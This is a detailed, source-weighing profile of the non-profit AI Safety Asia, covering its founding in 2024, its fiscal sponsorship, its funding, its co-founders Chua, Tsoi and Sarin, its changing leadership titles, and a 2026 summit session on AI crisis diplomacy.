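# AI Safety Asia (AISA): founding, founders and leadership

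## The founding in 2024, the legal home and the base

AI Safety Asia (AISA) is a non-profit that works on the governance of artificial intelligence in Asia. It was founded in 2024 and initially focused on Southeast Asia. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. AI safety means managing the technology's risks, from deepfakes and lost jobs to catastrophes. AISA divides its work into convening meetings, research and capacity building, which includes training officials and means giving them and their institutions the knowledge and contacts to govern AI themselves.

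*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, a report that AISA produced with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gives the fullest statement of why Asia needed such a body. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) argue that the United States, China and Europe are setting the world's AI rules because computing power, talent and finance are concentrated there. They add that the main models of governance are becoming fixed (industry-led in the United States, state-led in China and focused on consumer rights in the European Union), so a region that waits will have to live with norms it did not help to write. Southeast Asia has over 700 million people, and forecasts put its digital economy at almost $1 trillion by 2030.

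This claim about influence is plausible but too broad. Thailand and Vietnam have both drafted laws that borrow the EU's risk-based approach, which is consistent with rules arriving from elsewhere, but Chua and colleagues consider that borrowing sensible rather than harmful. The region also had policies of its own. By their count, six of the ten countries then in ASEAN, the region's main intergovernmental body, had published national AI strategies and had adopted voluntary frameworks or were close to doing so. One of AISA's own panellists had been Indonesia's delegate to the British AI summit. That leaves a narrower complaint of under-representation, along with a gap within the region. Chua and colleagues call catastrophic risk, and the risks of the most advanced systems, a major blind spot throughout the region, and training and meetings could plausibly help address it.

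AISA has described this mission with different emphasis. In the Brookings report, it aims to minimise the risks of AI adoption while helping societies adopt AI safely. *RAISE SEA* (2025), a Paris Peace Forum entry for a platform that would model AI disruption scenarios for Southeast Asian leaders, describes AISA as "urgently building Asia's AI Safety ecosystem". The scenarios include arms races and accidents with misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). Both texts date from 2025, so the difference probably reflects the audience more than a change of mind.

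### The first year

No public document gives a founding month. The earliest dated activity is a roundtable on Indonesia in September 2024, the first of six that together covered all eleven countries of Southeast Asia. Roundtables on the Philippines and Singapore followed in October and November. The remaining three, in 2025, covered Malaysia and Thailand in January, Brunei, Laos and Vietnam in February, and Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste in March. At all six, panellists discussed whether AI policy should concentrate on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, or on a wider range that includes misinformation and unemployment. AISA also polled panellists and listeners on how they would divide government resources between the two.

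Chua and colleagues put attendance at more than 1,000. Their figures for panellists differ slightly, with over 30 in the main text, 29 in the note on method, and 25 names in an appendix that they call exhaustive. They mark five of the 25 as advisers to AISA, including Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. It is unclear whether those five already advised AISA when they spoke, but the panels drew partly on people with ties to AISA, so they are not an outside check on its views.

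AISA's research line began with a failed funding bid. Shi Hao Lee's *SEA Observatory* appeared on Manifund, a platform where projects publish their budgets and donors make public offers. The proposal is undated, but Lee asked for at least $20,000 to last two months "until the end of 2024", which places it in the autumn. Lee, then AISA's technical lead, was a master's student at Cornell Tech and was doing the work as his thesis. His co-leads were Lyantoniette Chua and Edward Tsoi, whom he named as AISA's co-founders. They planned a public database of AI policy in Southeast Asia, with a map, sorted by country and type of entry. The entries would cover laws and policies, reports and indexes, events, funding and jobs, and a directory of experts. Civil servants would be able to look up what neighbouring countries, or other departments of their own government, had already written.

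The SEA AI Observatory raised no money on Manifund but went ahead, and by July 2025 Chua and colleagues were citing its counts of AI-related policy documents since 2020, which were at least 45 for Singapore, 23 for the Philippines and 12 for Malaysia. The counts include ASEAN-wide documents and some unrelated to safety, so they measure little beyond policy activity. The Observatory's website, *Mapping AI Policies Across Southeast Asia*, lists a lead, a software contributor and two advisers. It lists no translators, though Lee had budgeted for eleven part-time ones, so AISA seems to have built a cheaper version with the people it had.

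In 2024, Lee mentioned a governance training programme for civil servants, but the earliest description of a pilot is the Tech Nonprofit Job Board's May 2025 listing, *AISA Governance Academy* (2025). It advertised a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, in a programme that would start with the Philippines and Indonesia.

The Brookings report grew out of the roundtables. Two of its three authors came from AISA and the third was a Brookings fellow. They took the main points from each discussion, added desk research, and sent the country profiles back to the panellists for review. The report makes ten recommendations, four for ASEAN and six for national governments. Chua and colleagues acknowledge bias in the method. Countries that shared a session may have received less attention, and panellists from civil society mostly talked about government policy, perhaps because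 officials were sitting next to them. The web edition is dated 26 August 2025, when AISA was about a year old. Two days later the two organisations discussed the report at an online Brookings event, *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia*.

By March 2026 AISA had expanded beyond its first region. In a press release, AI Safety Asia (2026) said it had reached more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024, but did not explain how it counted them.

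### Ashgro and fiscal sponsorship

Lee described the Observatory as a new project "under a registered charity (Ashgro)". Ashgro is an American charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. A fiscal sponsor receives and administers money for a project, usually for a fee, so that the project doesn't need its own charity. Ashgro is the earliest legal home on record for any of AISA's work.

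Some funders, most commonly private foundations, can give only to public charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Fiscal sponsorship lets a small project receive their money without setting up its own charity, which takes time and legal work that it can rarely manage. Convergence Analysis, another sponsor in the field, describes the usual process in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The project signs an agreement with an established charity. The donor pays the charity, which holds the money, provides contracts and makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses. The charity also files the returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose.

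Ashgro generally offers the most complete form of fiscal sponsorship, known as Model A. Ashgro's *FAQs* explain that the project legally becomes Ashgro's own and the project lead becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro handles the accounting, grants, expenses and personnel work in return for a fee, typically 5% to 10% of the project's revenue. The project must also follow the rules for American charities, so it cannot support candidates for office and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation. A policy database fits well within those limits. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns that sponsors vary a good deal in how closely they supervise their projects, and nothing public shows how much say Ashgro had over AISA's work.

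Lee's budget for 12 months gives an idea of what a sponsor costs.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wages (two full-time equivalents) | $100,000 |
| Hosting and domain | $1,300 |
| Buffer of 10% | $10,130 |
| Ashgro's fee of 9% | $9,117 |
| Total | $120,547 |

The two full-time equivalents were divided among many small jobs. Each of the eleven countries would have a translator working a tenth of full time, collecting and checking data would take half of a full-time job, and a web developer would work four tenths of full time. Lee calculated both percentages on wages and hosting alone, a base of $101,300. Ashgro's general terms refer to total revenue, and 9% of the full $120,547 would be $10,849. The extra $1,700 or so would have had to come out of the buffer. The bid raised no money, so Ashgro received no share from it.

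Lee's sentence about Ashgro covers only the Observatory, and no public document shows that Ashgro hosted the rest of AISA. It may have, since the Observatory was an AISA project and AISA, a few months old and reliant on grants, was close to Ashgro's own description of a suitable client. AISA calls itself a "global non-profit", but that does not settle the question, because a sponsored project can fairly call itself a non-profit without being a legal entity.

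### The DotAsia agreement and the question of registration

In 2025 the DotAsia Foundation, a non-profit focused on Asia, received money for AISA from the funder Luminate. Luminate's grants page *DotAsia Foundation* lists the foundation as the grantee of $110,000 over 12 months, under the title "DotAsia (AI Safety Asia) 2025 Project Agreement". AISA appears only in the brackets. Luminate files the grant under "information ecosystems" and does not say what the money was for.

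AISA may have moved from Ashgro to DotAsia or used both at once, or DotAsia may have signed for only one piece of work. The title and the fixed term favour a single project agreement, which is also the explanation that assumes least. A change of host would be easier to support if there were some sign that the arrangement with Ashgro had ended, but none is public. Two simultaneous hosts are possible but awkward under Model A, where the sponsor takes in the whole project, because AISA would have had to divide its activities between them.

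Ashgro may no longer have been AISA's sponsor by early 2026, but the evidence is weak. AI Safety Asia's budget for an event in India, in *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, allots $2,500 of $60,000 to overhead and administration, about 4%, which is below Ashgro's usual range. However, a sponsor's fee could be in another line, and AISA offered donors a more detailed breakdown on request. The accounts of Ashgro and the DotAsia Foundation would be better evidence.

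AISA may also have acquired its own legal body. A web search found no company or charity in its name in Hong Kong, the Philippines, Singapore or the United States, but this is weak evidence until someone checks the official registers. Such bodies can be easy to find, though. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation, is listed on companieshouse.sg as *Singapore AI Safety Hub Ltd*, with a registration number, an address and a date of 29 December 2025. It is a public company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders but has members who guarantee its debts up to a set sum. A Hong Kong group raising money on Manifund plans to take the same form and apply for charity status, but only if it receives $60,000; its $20,000 budget would cover "basic incorporation". Young organisations have reasons to delay registering, and operating under a host organisation lets them do so.

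### The early money

AISA's only publicly recorded income for 2024 is $300 from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety. Lee expected the money to pay for three months of hosting, which roughly matches his estimate of $1,300 a year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors in the field, conflicts with Lee's account because it dates BlueDot's first grants to 2026. Lee's account deserves more weight because he was reporting money his own project had received.

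He also wrote that AISA was bundling the Observatory with other projects for an application to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in AI safety, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The outcome is unknown. Web searches find no grant to AISA under either of the funder's names. AISA may never have sent the application, or the funder may have turned it down. A grant could also have gone to a host and be listed under the host's name, and Coefficient Giving does not make all its grants public.

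The Luminate grant came next. In early 2026, JueYan Zhang offered AI Safety Asia $100,000. Zhang is a former BlackRock portfolio manager who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. AI Safety Asia had asked for $60,000 to hold a 55-minute session on "AI crisis diplomacy" at the India AI Impact Summit in February, hold two or three follow-up calls with interested governments and write a short private memo. With $100,000, it would also help run a reception for the new International AI Safety Report. After Zhang's offer, Manifund displayed the project as fully funded, but it still required a signed grant agreement and Manifund's own approval, so the money had not yet been paid.

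AI Safety Asia says both events took place, on 17 and 18 February, so the money probably arrived. This is not certain, because the Canadian High Commission in India was to cover the venue and core logistics of the reception.

If Zhang's offer went through, AISA's publicly visible funding totals $210,300, all but $300 of it from 2025 and 2026. It is unclear who paid for the 2024 roundtables. Volunteers may have done much of the work, or an undisclosed private gift may have funded it.

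### Manila, Hong Kong and Delaware

The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic-technology projects, places AISA in Manila. It lists the city in its entry for the organisation, *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*, and in its entry for the research arm that runs the Observatory, *AISA Policy Lab*. However, AISA's press release of 2 March 2026 has a Hong Kong dateline.

The dateline and the directory entries do not necessarily contradict each other. A dateline shows where an organisation issues its statements. A directory's location field may reflect where a founder lives or where the first staff worked, or it may be an unverified entry. Neither source gives a street address. The directory's two entries are three weeks more recent than the dateline, but they share a modification date, 23 March 2026, which looks more like a bulk update than a fresh check of AISA's location.

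Hong Kong fits what is known of Tsoi. His World Economic Forum profile, *Tsoi Mang Hin*, lists an advisory post at the city's Lingnan University and a charity he founded there. But a co-founder's ties to the city don't show that AISA has its head office there, and the staff seem to be spread out. AISA advertised for a manager to run its training programmes on the *Opportunities Board* of Effective Altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety work. The advert gave the location as "Remote (ASEAN)", which includes Manila but not Hong Kong, and described a "remote-first team". An AI system wrote the board's summary, so "remote-first team" may not be AISA's own phrase. It is consistent with the little else on record, which is that Lee was designing the Observatory while he studied in New York.

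AISA's legal seat depends on which organization hosts its work. Ashgro is a Delaware corporation, and any AISA work it sponsored under Model A legally belonged to it, wherever the people doing the work lived. The DotAsia Foundation was answerable to the funder for work under the Luminate agreement. A directory field and a dateline are not enough evidence to call AISA "headquartered" in either Manila or Hong Kong.

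## The three co-founders and their earlier work

The earliest document to name AISA's co-founders, Lee's Observatory proposal of autumn 2024, lists two, Lyantoniette Chua and Edward Tsoi. Chua and colleagues named the same two in August 2025, when their list of contributors gave Tsoi as "Co-Founder" and Supheakmungkol Sarin only as "Executive Director". By December 2025, The Org's *Supheakmungkol Sarin*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, listed Sarin as a co-founder too. Tech Policy Press' *Supheakmungkol Sarin*, his author page at an online magazine about technology and democracy, also lists him as a co-founder. The page is undated but probably dates from about 29 June 2026, when the magazine published an article by Sarin.

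No public source gives the date when Sarin joined. He was at AISA by August 2025, and the evidence that he arrived after the founding is weaker than it looks. Lee was naming the people who led one project and had no need to list every founder. Sarin did not speak at any of the six roundtables of 2024 and 2025, but neither did Chua or Tsoi, so his absence is not evidence of when he joined. The contributor list is better evidence, because Chua was the report's chief editor and presumably knew who had founded AISA with her, yet the list gives the co-founder title to Tsoi and not to Sarin. However, it gives each AISA contributor only one title, and "Executive Director" may have seemed more useful for Sarin. The evidence supports no more than the possibility that he joined after the founding and received the co-founder title later, as senior early recruits at young organisations sometimes do.

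The World Economic Forum heads its profile of Tsoi "CEO and Founder" but calls him "Co-Founder & CEO" in the text. The heading is probably imprecise, because the same profile calls him "the founder" of a charity that he set up with another student, and no other source credits him with founding AISA alone.

### Edward Tsoi

Tsoi's public record begins more than a decade before AISA's, though some of it is under another name. The World Economic Forum lists him as Tsoi Mang Hin, with the family name first, but calls him "Edward" in the text.

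Tsoi's earliest known project is Connecting Myanmar, a Hong Kong charity that supports education. *Tuning In*, Li's undated interview with Tsoi for the Asian business news site KrASIA, traces the charity to the summer of 2011. Tsoi and Rose Tsui, both university students from Hong Kong, volunteered as teachers in Mae Sot, a Thai town on the border with Myanmar. Their pupils included young refugees. They started the charity in 2012 to connect young people in Myanmar and Hong Kong. Tsoi told Li that the people he met on the border needed a lot of financial support and were also among the most generous he had met. He first visited Myanmar in 2012, during its political reforms, and remembered heavy censorship and that poorer people could not get mobile phones.

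According to the World Economic Forum profile, the charity has supported education in Myanmar since 2011, probably counting from the teaching trip. Li says it has helped 7,000 students, but doesn't explain how it helped them or who counted them. The charity now runs a conditional cash transfer project with initial funding of €1 million, according to the profile. Such schemes pay families who meet a condition, often that their children stay in school. The profile doesn't name the condition or the funder. Still, the charity began as a student project and is running a programme of that size more than ten years later, which is good evidence that Tsoi can raise money and keep an organisation going.

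His business career is harder to check. According to the profile, he led the Asia-Pacific business of a "late-stage startup" that had raised more than 100 million (currency unstated), managing its business development team and setting its growth strategy. The profile gives no company name or dates, so an outsider cannot confirm the job or tell how long it lasted. He also advised PwC, State Street, CLSA, Nomura, Credit Suisse and Macquarie on a programme that matched companies with non-profits. This could mean a long engagement with each firm or a single scheme in which all six took part.

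He served on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong, where he advised on fundraising and how to engage supporters. He holds a Master of Laws with distinction from the University of Hong Kong. The profile lists no legal practice, but it includes a presentation at a media policy institute run by Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies, which suggests an interest in regulation. His AI credentials are a talk at a generative AI summit at Jesus College, Oxford, and a seat on the advisory board of Lingnan University's master's programme in AI and the Future. Both may have come after AISA's founding. If so, nothing public connects him with AI before then.

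So Tsoi probably brought AISA experience in fundraising, partnerships and running a non-profit. This experience matters a good deal to a new organisation that depends on grants and holds events with other institutions. It also fits his job at AISA, which, according to the profile, is to drive its overall strategy.

### Supheakmungkol Sarin

Sarin has the longest record in AI of the three. According to his Tech Policy Press biography, growing up in Cambodia after the genocide led to his commitment to spreading technology more fairly. He earned a Doctor of Science degree (in machine learning, according to The Org) from Waseda University in Tokyo and has written more than 40 publications.

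At Google, Sarin worked on technology for 35 under-resourced languages, which have too little text or recorded speech to train AI systems well. He also oversaw Crowdsource, a platform where volunteers supply and check training data, with the aim of making machine learning fairer across Google's products. AI systems tend to perform worse for languages and groups of people that are scarce in their training data, so collecting more examples should narrow the gap. Tech Policy Press says his efforts have affected more than a billion users, but this figure reflects Google's size more than his own contribution, since almost any change to a shared Google product could reach that many people.

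This experience is directly relevant to AISA's region. Chua and colleagues write that a shortage of data makes it hard to build AI assistants in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, and that smaller regional languages are even worse off. They thank Sarin as a contributor but do not say which parts he influenced.

Sarin probably moved into international institutions after Google, though his biographies give no dates. He was Head of Data and AI Ecosystems at the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders. There he helped establish the AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments and researchers, and co-led an initiative on safe systems and technologies. He also led work on the Forum's first AI Governance Summit and launched a council on "data equity", which dealt with inequalities in who benefits from data. The Forum created the Alliance in 2023, so Sarin was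 still there within about a year of AISA's founding.

The UN Secretary-General set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how the world should govern the technology, and the biography calls Sarin an "AI Expert to the members". He therefore advised people on the body but was not a member. It is not public which members he advised, or on what.

Sarin also founded AI Equity Advisory, a consultancy that helps organisations use AI for what The Org calls "equitable growth". The Org also lists him as a senior technology consultant at the World Bank. Both roles appear in the present tense beside his AISA post, so AISA may be one of several commitments. He was previously president of the Internet Society's San Francisco Bay Area chapter, where he campaigned for wider internet access.

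Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) give their opinions on AI governance in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, written just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. They argue that almost nobody would disagree that AI should benefit all of humanity, and that the difficult part is building institutions to make it happen. They want the "global majority", the countries usually called developing, to help design those institutions. AISA makes the same complaint about Southeast Asia's representation.

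Sarin's career is the most detailed of the three, but most of the detail comes from biographies that he probably supplied or approved. His employers and doctorate would be easy to verify, but phrases such as "pivotal role" would be harder to verify because many people contribute to an alliance of that kind.

### Lyantoniette Chua

Chua has the shortest record of the three, but it includes the most clearly dated AI policy work by any of the founders before AISA. On 12 May 2023 she co-chaired The Ambit's *Public Call on Ethics, Safety, and Governance of AI in the Philippines* (2023), a petition to Philippine ministries, members of Congress and the committee that advised on the country's AI roadmap. It lists her as founder and global convenor of The Ambit, a civic organisation for the "Majority World", and as a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American group that compares countries'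 AI policies.

Philippine legislators had begun to worry about copyright and outsourcing jobs, and had proposed measures on each. The Ambit considered this approach piecemeal. It welcomed two broader bills and made 13 recommendations of its own. It said the government should publish a national AI strategy, as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam had already done, and set up a national committee on AI ethics, safety and governance with members from outside the capital. The government should also retrain workers, including those in outsourcing, protect children and other vulnerable groups from manipulation with generative AI, and answer complaints within a fixed time. Another recommendation was to adopt the advice in *AI and Democratic Values*, an index produced by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the petition and so had an interest in this recommendation.

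Several of these ideas resemble AISA's later work. The Ambit wanted a public dashboard of AI roadmaps and risks, with the risks sorted into imminent, longer-term and existential. AISA's Observatory and roundtables covered similar topics. The Ambit also planned to do research, form alliances and train policymakers, which is close to how AISA divides its own work. Many policy non-profits do all three, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that AISA drew on The Ambit. But Chua helped to lead both organisations, so she probably carried some ideas over.

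Indonesia may provide a more specific link. The World Economic Forum's *Fiel Aquino*, a profile of Chua's co-chair, says that The Ambit advised Philippine legislators and worked with KORIKA, an Indonesian body for AI research and innovation, on ways for the public to take part in AI policy. KORIKA's president, Hammam Riza, spoke at AISA's first roundtable in September 2024, and Chua and colleagues list him as an adviser to AISA. The profile does not date the work with KORIKA, but if it came first, Chua's old network could have given AISA one of its earliest senior contacts.

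Aquino's profile lists him as a co-founder of The Ambit in 2023 and does not mention Chua. The petition, from the same year, names Chua as founder of the global organisation and Aquino as founder of its Philippine chapter. The two accounts are compatible, but the petition is the better source for their roles. The profile describes The Ambit's work in the past tense, and Aquino has worked for another organisation, Safe AI Philippines, since 2025, so The Ambit may have closed or become inactive by then.

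After AISA's founding, Chua expanded her proposals from one country to the whole region. In a 2025 opinion article excerpted in the Brookings report, she and two co-authors suggested a plan for three successive chairs of ASEAN. Malaysia would start a regional AI safety network in 2025, the Philippines would concentrate on training in 2026, and Singapore would finish in 2027 with a declaration on AI governance and a roadmap to 2030. The plan does not require ASEAN's members to adopt identical laws, which would be difficult in an organisation that works by consensus.

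Chua's education and her work before 2023 are unknown. The petition shows her more clearly as an organiser and policy advocate than as a researcher, and her best-known research, the Brookings report, dates from her time at AISA.

### How the backgrounds fit together

The three co-founders' backgrounds complement each other well. Tsoi had run a charity and worked in sales, Sarin knew the technology and the institutions that discuss it, and Chua had already tried to influence a Southeast Asian government. There is no account of how they met, so it is unclear whether they divided the work along those lines from the beginning. If Sarin joined later than the other two, AISA started with a fundraiser and an advocate but no technologist.

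None of the co-founders' biographies mentions a job in a national government, a notable gap given that AISA trains officials. Sarin and Chua had worked with policymakers from outside government, and AISA's roundtables brought in people with government experience, including a former Indonesian trade minister. The biographies also don't mention technical research on keeping advanced AI under control. Sarin comes closest, with his doctorate and the safe systems initiative, but his work at Google was about data, languages and fairness.

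In their earlier work, all three co-founders were concerned with people whom technology or politics leaves out. This concern is explicit in Chua's petition and Sarin's work on languages. Tsoi's charity shared it but had nothing to do with AI. This partly explains why AISA talks so much about Asia's under-representation. AISA's interest in catastrophic risk is harder to trace to the founders' earlier work. The clearest sign is that the petition includes existential risks among those the dashboard should map, but most of the petition is about rights, jobs and public accountability.

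### Ties to effective altruism

"Effective-altruism-adjacent" can mean that someone holds the movement's views, works for its organisations, knows its members or takes its money. The evidence for each of these claims varies from founder to founder.

Of the three co-founders, only Chua has a recorded personal link to effective altruism. Elmerei Cuevas, then executive director of Effective Altruism Philippines, was one of five founding members of The Ambit's Philippine council. The other four were the head of a data company, a university lecturer in law, the organiser of a programming group and an advocate from a freethinkers' society. Effective Altruism Philippines was not one of the petition's supporting organisations. Chua therefore worked with a leader of the movement in a mixed coalition, which makes it defensible to call her "adjacent" in the loosest sense but does not make her a member.

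Tsoi has no comparable link to effective altruism, and calling him or Sarin an effective altruist would be a guess. Tsoi's charity runs a cash transfer project. Effective altruists have long been interested in cash transfers, but governments and development agencies also use them widely. His known affiliations are in education, human rights and business. Sarin's are with Google, the World Economic Forum, the United Nations and the World Bank, and his public writing is about equity and representation.

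AISA itself has clearer ties to effective altruism, through Ashgro, BlueDot Impact and the planned application to Open Philanthropy. Donors connected with the movement fund so much AI safety work that a new organisation in the field would probably approach some of them whatever its founders believed. Luminate is not an effective altruist funder, and AISA's Manifund request for the India summit relied on arguments that would appeal well beyond the movement, such as the need for governments to coordinate against deepfake fraud, cyberattacks and damage to essential infrastructure.

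## Who has led AISA and how the roles changed

In August 2025 AISA had two executive directors, Sarin, whose title named no specific area, and Chua, who was executive director for "strategic futures & global affairs". Sources from 2026 list Tsoi as chief executive, Sarin as chief research officer, and Alejandro Reyes, a Hong Kong academic and former Canadian government adviser, as chief strategy officer. A web search found no AISA announcement of these changes, so the dates come from speaker lists, biographies and one press release.

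Biographies don't reliably show when someone held a role, because they can be out of date. A copy of the University of Hong Kong's *Honorary / Adjunct / Visiting / Part-time Faculty members* saved on 8 July 2025 already called Reyes an "adviser" to AISA. The university's *Associated faculty members* still had the same text in September 2026, six months after AISA had publicly called him its Chief Strategy Officer. Tsoi's World Economic Forum profile could also be out of date, since its only date is a 2026 copyright line. The Org's profile of Sarin could be too, since it was online in December 2025 but may be older.

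Tech Policy Press probably published its biographies of Sarin and Adrian Mak, AISA's Chief of Staff for Global Affairs, with their joint article of about 29 June 2026. The latest evidence of anyone holding an AISA post is Mak's University of Hong Kong page, which still listed his AISA job at the end of August 2026.

| Date | Person | Title at AISA | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Chua, Tsoi | Co-founders | Lee's Observatory proposal |
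| Autumn 2024 | Shi Hao Lee | Technical lead | Lee's Observatory proposal |
| By 8 July 2025 | Reyes | Adviser | University of Hong Kong |
| August 2025 | Sarin | Executive Director | Chua and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Chua | Co-founder; executive director for strategic futures & global affairs | Chua and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Tsoi | Co-founder | Chua and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Philip Tham | Lead analyst | Chua and colleagues |
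| August 2025 | Anonyo Mitra | Capacity Building Lead | Chua and colleagues |
| August 2025 | Shi Hao Lee | Former Insight and Technical Lead | Chua and colleagues |
| By December 2025 | Sarin | Co-founder and Executive Director | The Org |
| 17 February 2026, in a release of 2 March | Reyes | Chief Strategy Officer | AI Safety Asia |
| Undated, online in 2026 | Tsoi | Co-founder and CEO | World Economic Forum |
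| About 29 June 2026 | Sarin | Co-founder and Chief Research Officer | Tech Policy Press |
| About 29 June 2026 | Mak | Chief of Staff for Global Affairs | Tech Policy Press |
| End of August 2026 | Mak | Chief of Staff (Global Affairs) | University of Hong Kong |

### From executive directors to chief officers

The executive director of a non-profit is usually its most senior employee. If AISA used the title that way, Sarin was running the organisation in August 2025, while Chua handled its outside relations and longer-term thinking. Tsoi's title at the time, "Co-Founder", does not indicate what he did. He gave the opening remarks at the online event on 28 August, while Sarin and Chua sat on the panel. The head of the host organisation often opens an event, but the person who arranged the partnership could equally do it.

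Tsoi probably became chief executive later, when Sarin gave up the title of executive director or shortly before. The report and the Brookings event page both list him only as a co-founder, and a non-profit with both an executive director and a chief executive would be unusual because the two titles generally mean the same job. He may already have been chief executive by then, since Brookings shortened Chua's title to "Co-Founder" on the event page, two days after the report had given it in full, and could have shortened his too.

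Sarin's title changed between 28 August 2025 and about 29 June 2026, and no earlier than December if The Org's undated profile was current then. AISA may have changed all three men's titles in a single reorganisation, in which case his changed by mid-February, when Reyes appeared as Chief Strategy Officer. There is no direct evidence that the profile was current in December or that the three titles changed together.

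The newer titles fit two of AISA's three lines of work fairly well. Sarin's title covers research, and Reyes and Mak seem to deal mostly with governments and other institutions, which is close to what AISA calls convening. Nobody named in the 2026 sources has a title that covers capacity building, even though training officials is central to AISA's purpose. Mitra had that job in August 2025, and someone may well still have it, since sources of this kind tend to name senior people and speakers.

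The division of work between the chief officers is less clear. According to the World Economic Forum, Tsoi drives AISA's "overall strategy", which sounds a lot like a Chief Strategy Officer's job. The titles also don't show who reports to whom, who can hire staff or sign agreements, or who works for AISA full time. At least some of the officers had other jobs. Mak, for instance, was teaching media law and working on international disputes in August 2026.

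### Chua's post and the leadership in late 2026

Chua co-founded AISA in 2024, but it is unclear whether she still has a role there. Her last dated title at AISA is from August 2025, and a web search found no page from 2026 that gives her a post there or reports her leaving.

Both parts of Chua's 2025 title have since appeared in other people's titles, strategy in Reyes's and global affairs in Mak's. AISA may have divided her responsibilities between them. But a chief of staff normally works for someone more senior, so Mak's title would also make sense if Chua still headed global affairs and he supported her. AISA's March 2026 press release doesn't mention her, but it also omits Tsoi and Sarin. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation by much, so Chua is most accurately described as "co-founder, and an executive director as of August 2025".

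Tsoi is the most likely person to be leading AISA in late 2026. He is the only person listed in the top job in a source from that year, and Sarin's move to a research title is consistent with this. But the profile that lists him is undated, and no public source confirms his position after the summer.

### Alejandro Reyes and the session in India

Reyes brought AISA experience inside a national government, which the co-founders' biographies lack. According to the University of Hong Kong, he advised Canada's foreign minister in 2002, working on the G8 and a foreign policy review. He later spent two years at the Canadian foreign ministry, where he set up and led an Asia-Pacific policy planning unit that began drafting the Indo-Pacific Strategy Canada launched in 2022. He started out as a journalist, spending 13 years at the magazine *Asiaweek* in Hong Kong and Singapore. He was born in the Philippines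 and is a Canadian citizen.

Reyes may have been advising AISA within about a year of its founding. The university profile that calls him an adviser also lists a book chapter as "to be published by Routledge in early 2025", so that part of the page dates from 2024 or very early 2025. The university could have updated his biography at a different time, though, so July 2025 is the safer date.

In either case, he already had some connection to AISA when he moderated the Brookings event in August 2025. Brookings identified him only as scholar-in-residence at the Asia Society Hong Kong Center. The report listed him as a contributor and gave that post and his professorship, but not his connection to AISA. Viewers who relied on the programme would have taken him for a neutral chair, though an adviser can moderate fairly. Less than six months later, he chaired a discussion as an AISA officer.

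That discussion was "AI Crisis Diplomacy: Governing AI in a Fragmented World", held on 17 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, a large intergovernmental meeting in New Delhi. AISA organised it with two partners. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a professional body. Reyes moderated five speakers:

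- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister
- Yuko Harayama, a Japanese specialist in science policy
- Wan Sie Lee, who directs AI governance and safety at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority
- Azizjon Azimi, founding chair of Tajikistan's AI council

They worked from three imagined crises. In one, a deepfake damages relations between two countries before anyone can show it is false. In another, a cyberattack carried out with AI spreads across several jurisdictions. In the last, an autonomous system runs infrastructure in one country from servers in another and affects a third country, so no single ministry is clearly responsible.

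According to AI Safety Asia, participants in the discussion rejected the idea that AI moves too fast to regulate. Governments already set acceptable levels of risk for aircraft, nuclear power and medicines, and they require evidence that products meet them. AISA also says the main gap in crisis response is below the level of ministers. Countries have diplomatic channels, but AI testers in different countries have few ways to reach each other quickly. Testing models jointly would help because regulators who have worked together are more likely to call each other and compare what they know before a dispute escalates. The proposal is sensible and fairly modest, and it suits AISA, which can introduce technical officials to one another but cannot bind their governments.

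The session shows how AISA's leadership works with scientists and governments. In its funding proposal, AISA took responsibility for setting the agenda, choosing and briefing speakers, and running the event. Russell and the other partners supplied the scientific authority. Some of the official contacts already knew AISA. Wan Sie Lee had contributed to the Brookings report and sat on the panel that Reyes moderated in August. AISA also co-hosted a reception for the International AI Safety Report at the Canadian High Commission on 18 February. Its partners for the reception included Mila, a Quebec AI institute, and one of Mila's vice presidents had also contributed to the Brookings report. Reyes's years in the Canadian foreign ministry may have helped AISA get the venue, although Mila, which is also Canadian, could have arranged it without him.

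AISA had described the session as "ministerial-level", but its published list of speakers identifies no serving minister. The proposal defined success as three or four concrete proposals being designed jointly with governments or institutions, at least one of them with support from a senior decision-maker. AISA planned to schedule follow-up calls within two weeks and to send attendees a private memo within ten working days. Its press release came out one day before both deadlines and reported no proposals or calls. Such work would probably be confidential, so the lack of news is not evidence of failure, but nothing public shows that the session changed what any government does.

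### The second tier

Adrian Mak is a lawyer qualified in New York and Hong Kong who works on AI liability, data protection and international disputes. He was the first fellow of the AI initiative at Stanford Law School, where he supported courses on content moderation and AI governance. His title suggests that he coordinates AISA's outside relations. His disputes work would be useful for crisis diplomacy, but AISA's release does not mention him in connection with the India session.

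The evidence on when Mak joined AISA conflicts. Stanford Law School's *Adrian Mak*, in a copy from February 2026, does not mention AISA, which suggests he joined later. But it calls him a "former director" of a dispute resolution firm, while his Tech Policy Press biography, which does mention AISA, describes him as still a director, on academic leave. If both biographies were accurate when written and refer to the same firm, the Tech Policy Press one is older, and he had joined AISA by February. He may have left AISA out of his university profile. He was certainly at AISA by the summer of 2026.

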